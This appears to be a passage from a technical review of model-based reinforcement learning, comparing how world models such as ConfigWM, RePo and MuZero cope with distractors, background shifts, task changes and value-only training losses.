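A model that works when trained with distractors may still fail if distractors first appear in deployment. Shen and colleagues tested the two situations separately. The table gives success rates in percent. LeWM is one of the image models from the AnyGoal comparison, and DINOv2-WM uses a fixed general-purpose image encoder with the same kind of dynamics model as ConfigWM.

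| Task | Model | No distractors | Eight, also in training | Eight, dynamics trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | LeWM | 100 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Two rooms | DINOv2-WM | 98.0 | 52.7 | 40.7 |
| Two rooms | ConfigWM | 97.3 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Pushing a block | LeWM | 81.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Pushing a block | DINOv2-WM | 58.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Pushing a block | ConfigWM | 49.3 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
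| Moving a cube | LeWM | 80.7 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
| Moving a cube | DINOv2-WM | 81.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Moving a cube | ConfigWM | 83.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

Training with distractors did not reliably help the other models, unsurprisingly, since their training gave no information about which of nine similar objects matters. ConfigWM did much better, although without distractors it was far worse than LeWM at pushing the block. A random policy succeeds at the cube task 53.3% of the time, so ConfigWM's advantage on that task is smaller than it looks.

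ConfigWM's encoder had already trained on images with up to eight distractors before the test in the last column. Only ConfigWM's dynamics model trained without them. The other models never had paired images showing what to ignore. The result therefore shows that a dynamics model can work with an encoder that already filters distractors, but not how the encoder would handle unfamiliar ones.

In a further test, the researchers used image-editing software to add irrelevant objects to real photographs and trained encoders to remove their influence. On new photographs, the encoders' features contained less information about the added objects and almost as much about the relevant ones. This test did not involve planning.

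RePo's performance dropped when it was trained against static backgrounds and then tested against video backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues conclude that its encoder is resilient to variation present in training but becomes unreliable under a large shift. A new background can change the encoder's output unpredictably even if the robot's dynamics stay the same.

Retraining only the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost performance within 50,000 steps. The retrained encoder's outputs have to stay within the range of the original encoder's, but each output doesn't have to be as common as before, because a robot with a poorly adapted encoder visits different states at first. The method also needs ten pairs of trajectories that show the same states with both backgrounds. Such pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but would be hard to record in a real room.

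Policy-shaped prediction also recovered quickly when Hutson and colleagues changed the background grids partway through training, but the agent kept learning after the change, and they ran the test only twice. Among these experiments, Alver and Precup's varied agent is the clearest success without further training. It trained with four colors and then handled new colors and shapes.

### When the next task needs something else

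Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's dynamics model depends on the task it was trained for. It cannot support tasks that need information its encoder discarded. They suggest predicting several rewards at once, but this would help only with tasks whose rewards resemble those used in training.

Policy-shaped prediction keeps some of the reconstruction loss on every pixel, and it adapted quickly when Hutson and colleagues switched a simulated walker's task from running to standing. This is an easy test, because both tasks depend on the same body. ConfigWM can switch between objects without retraining, as long as its training included similar descriptions. But someone has to know which object matters, and if the description omits an important obstacle, the model could omit it too.

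An agent that models the whole scene may also fail to adapt. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent first learns that one goal is worth 4 and another is worth 2. The reward for the first goal then drops to 1, and during further training the agent can only visit the area around that goal. It should now head for the second goal from anywhere outside that area.

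Earlier studies had found that PlaNet and Dreamer fail this kind of test. If they keep all their old data, the outdated reward of 4 interferes with learning the new one. If they keep only recent data, they forget the goal worth 2. Alver and colleagues used separate models for different regions of the state space and updated only the one for the region that changed, which greatly improved adaptation. They also call these "partial models", but each covers part of the state space and may include every variable.

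### Models trained only to predict value

MuZero, the planning system that did surprisingly well in the tests of confounded partial models, learns its model without reconstructing images. Training starts from a logged state and runs the logged actions through the model for several steps. It then compares the predicted rewards, values and action choices with targets from the log and from earlier planning, but doesn't check whether the predicted states are right.

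Jiang shows that when the environment is random, the reward part of this loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. In a version of his example adapted to the robot, pressing a button unlocks either door A or door B with equal probability, and a light shows which one. Pushing the unlocked door earns a reward of 1, and pushing the other earns 0. In the log, the robot chose a door at random.

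The correct model also unlocks a door at random, but its choice matches the real one only half the time. Its predicted reward is wrong by 1 in half the cases, so its average squared error is 1/2. In a wrong model, the button always leads to a state where pushing either door earns 1/2. This model's predicted reward is always off by 1/2, so its average squared error is only 1/4. The wrong model has the lower error even with unlimited data, but it predicts a return of 1/2 for a robot that follows the light, when the true return is 1.

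The loss compares outcomes without using the state that actually followed the button press. Averaging the correct model's predictions over many random draws would lower its error to 1/4, the same as the other model's, so the loss still would not distinguish the two.

In deterministic environments, unlimited data covering every action sequence would solve the problem. But Jiang proves that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if no state-action pair is more than twice as common under the new policy as in the log. A wrong model can predict every reward correctly except after one particular sequence of actions. If each action is chosen at random from two options, a given sequence of 20 actions occurs about once in a million attempts. A model that learns to predict each next state can instead combine steps from different trajectories.

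These are worst cases, constructed to show what the loss can't guarantee. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained 20 to 30 agents in each of three deterministic environments: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the video game Breakout. To measure how accurate the trained models were, they compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned.

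The model's predictions were very accurate over short horizons for the policy that had collected the data, but errors grew over the 5 to 10 steps the model was trained on. Accuracy fell for other policies as their behavior moved further from the data, which limits what planning can achieve.

Planning nevertheless improved MuZero's scores substantially over taking actions directly from its policy network. Some of that improvement may come from the separate value network, which scores the states at the end of each search. MuZero's search also favors actions to which the policy network assigns high probability. A study by He and colleagues found that this keeps the search closer to actions for which the model is accurate, which reduces the harm from its errors but also limits how far planning can move from the current policy.
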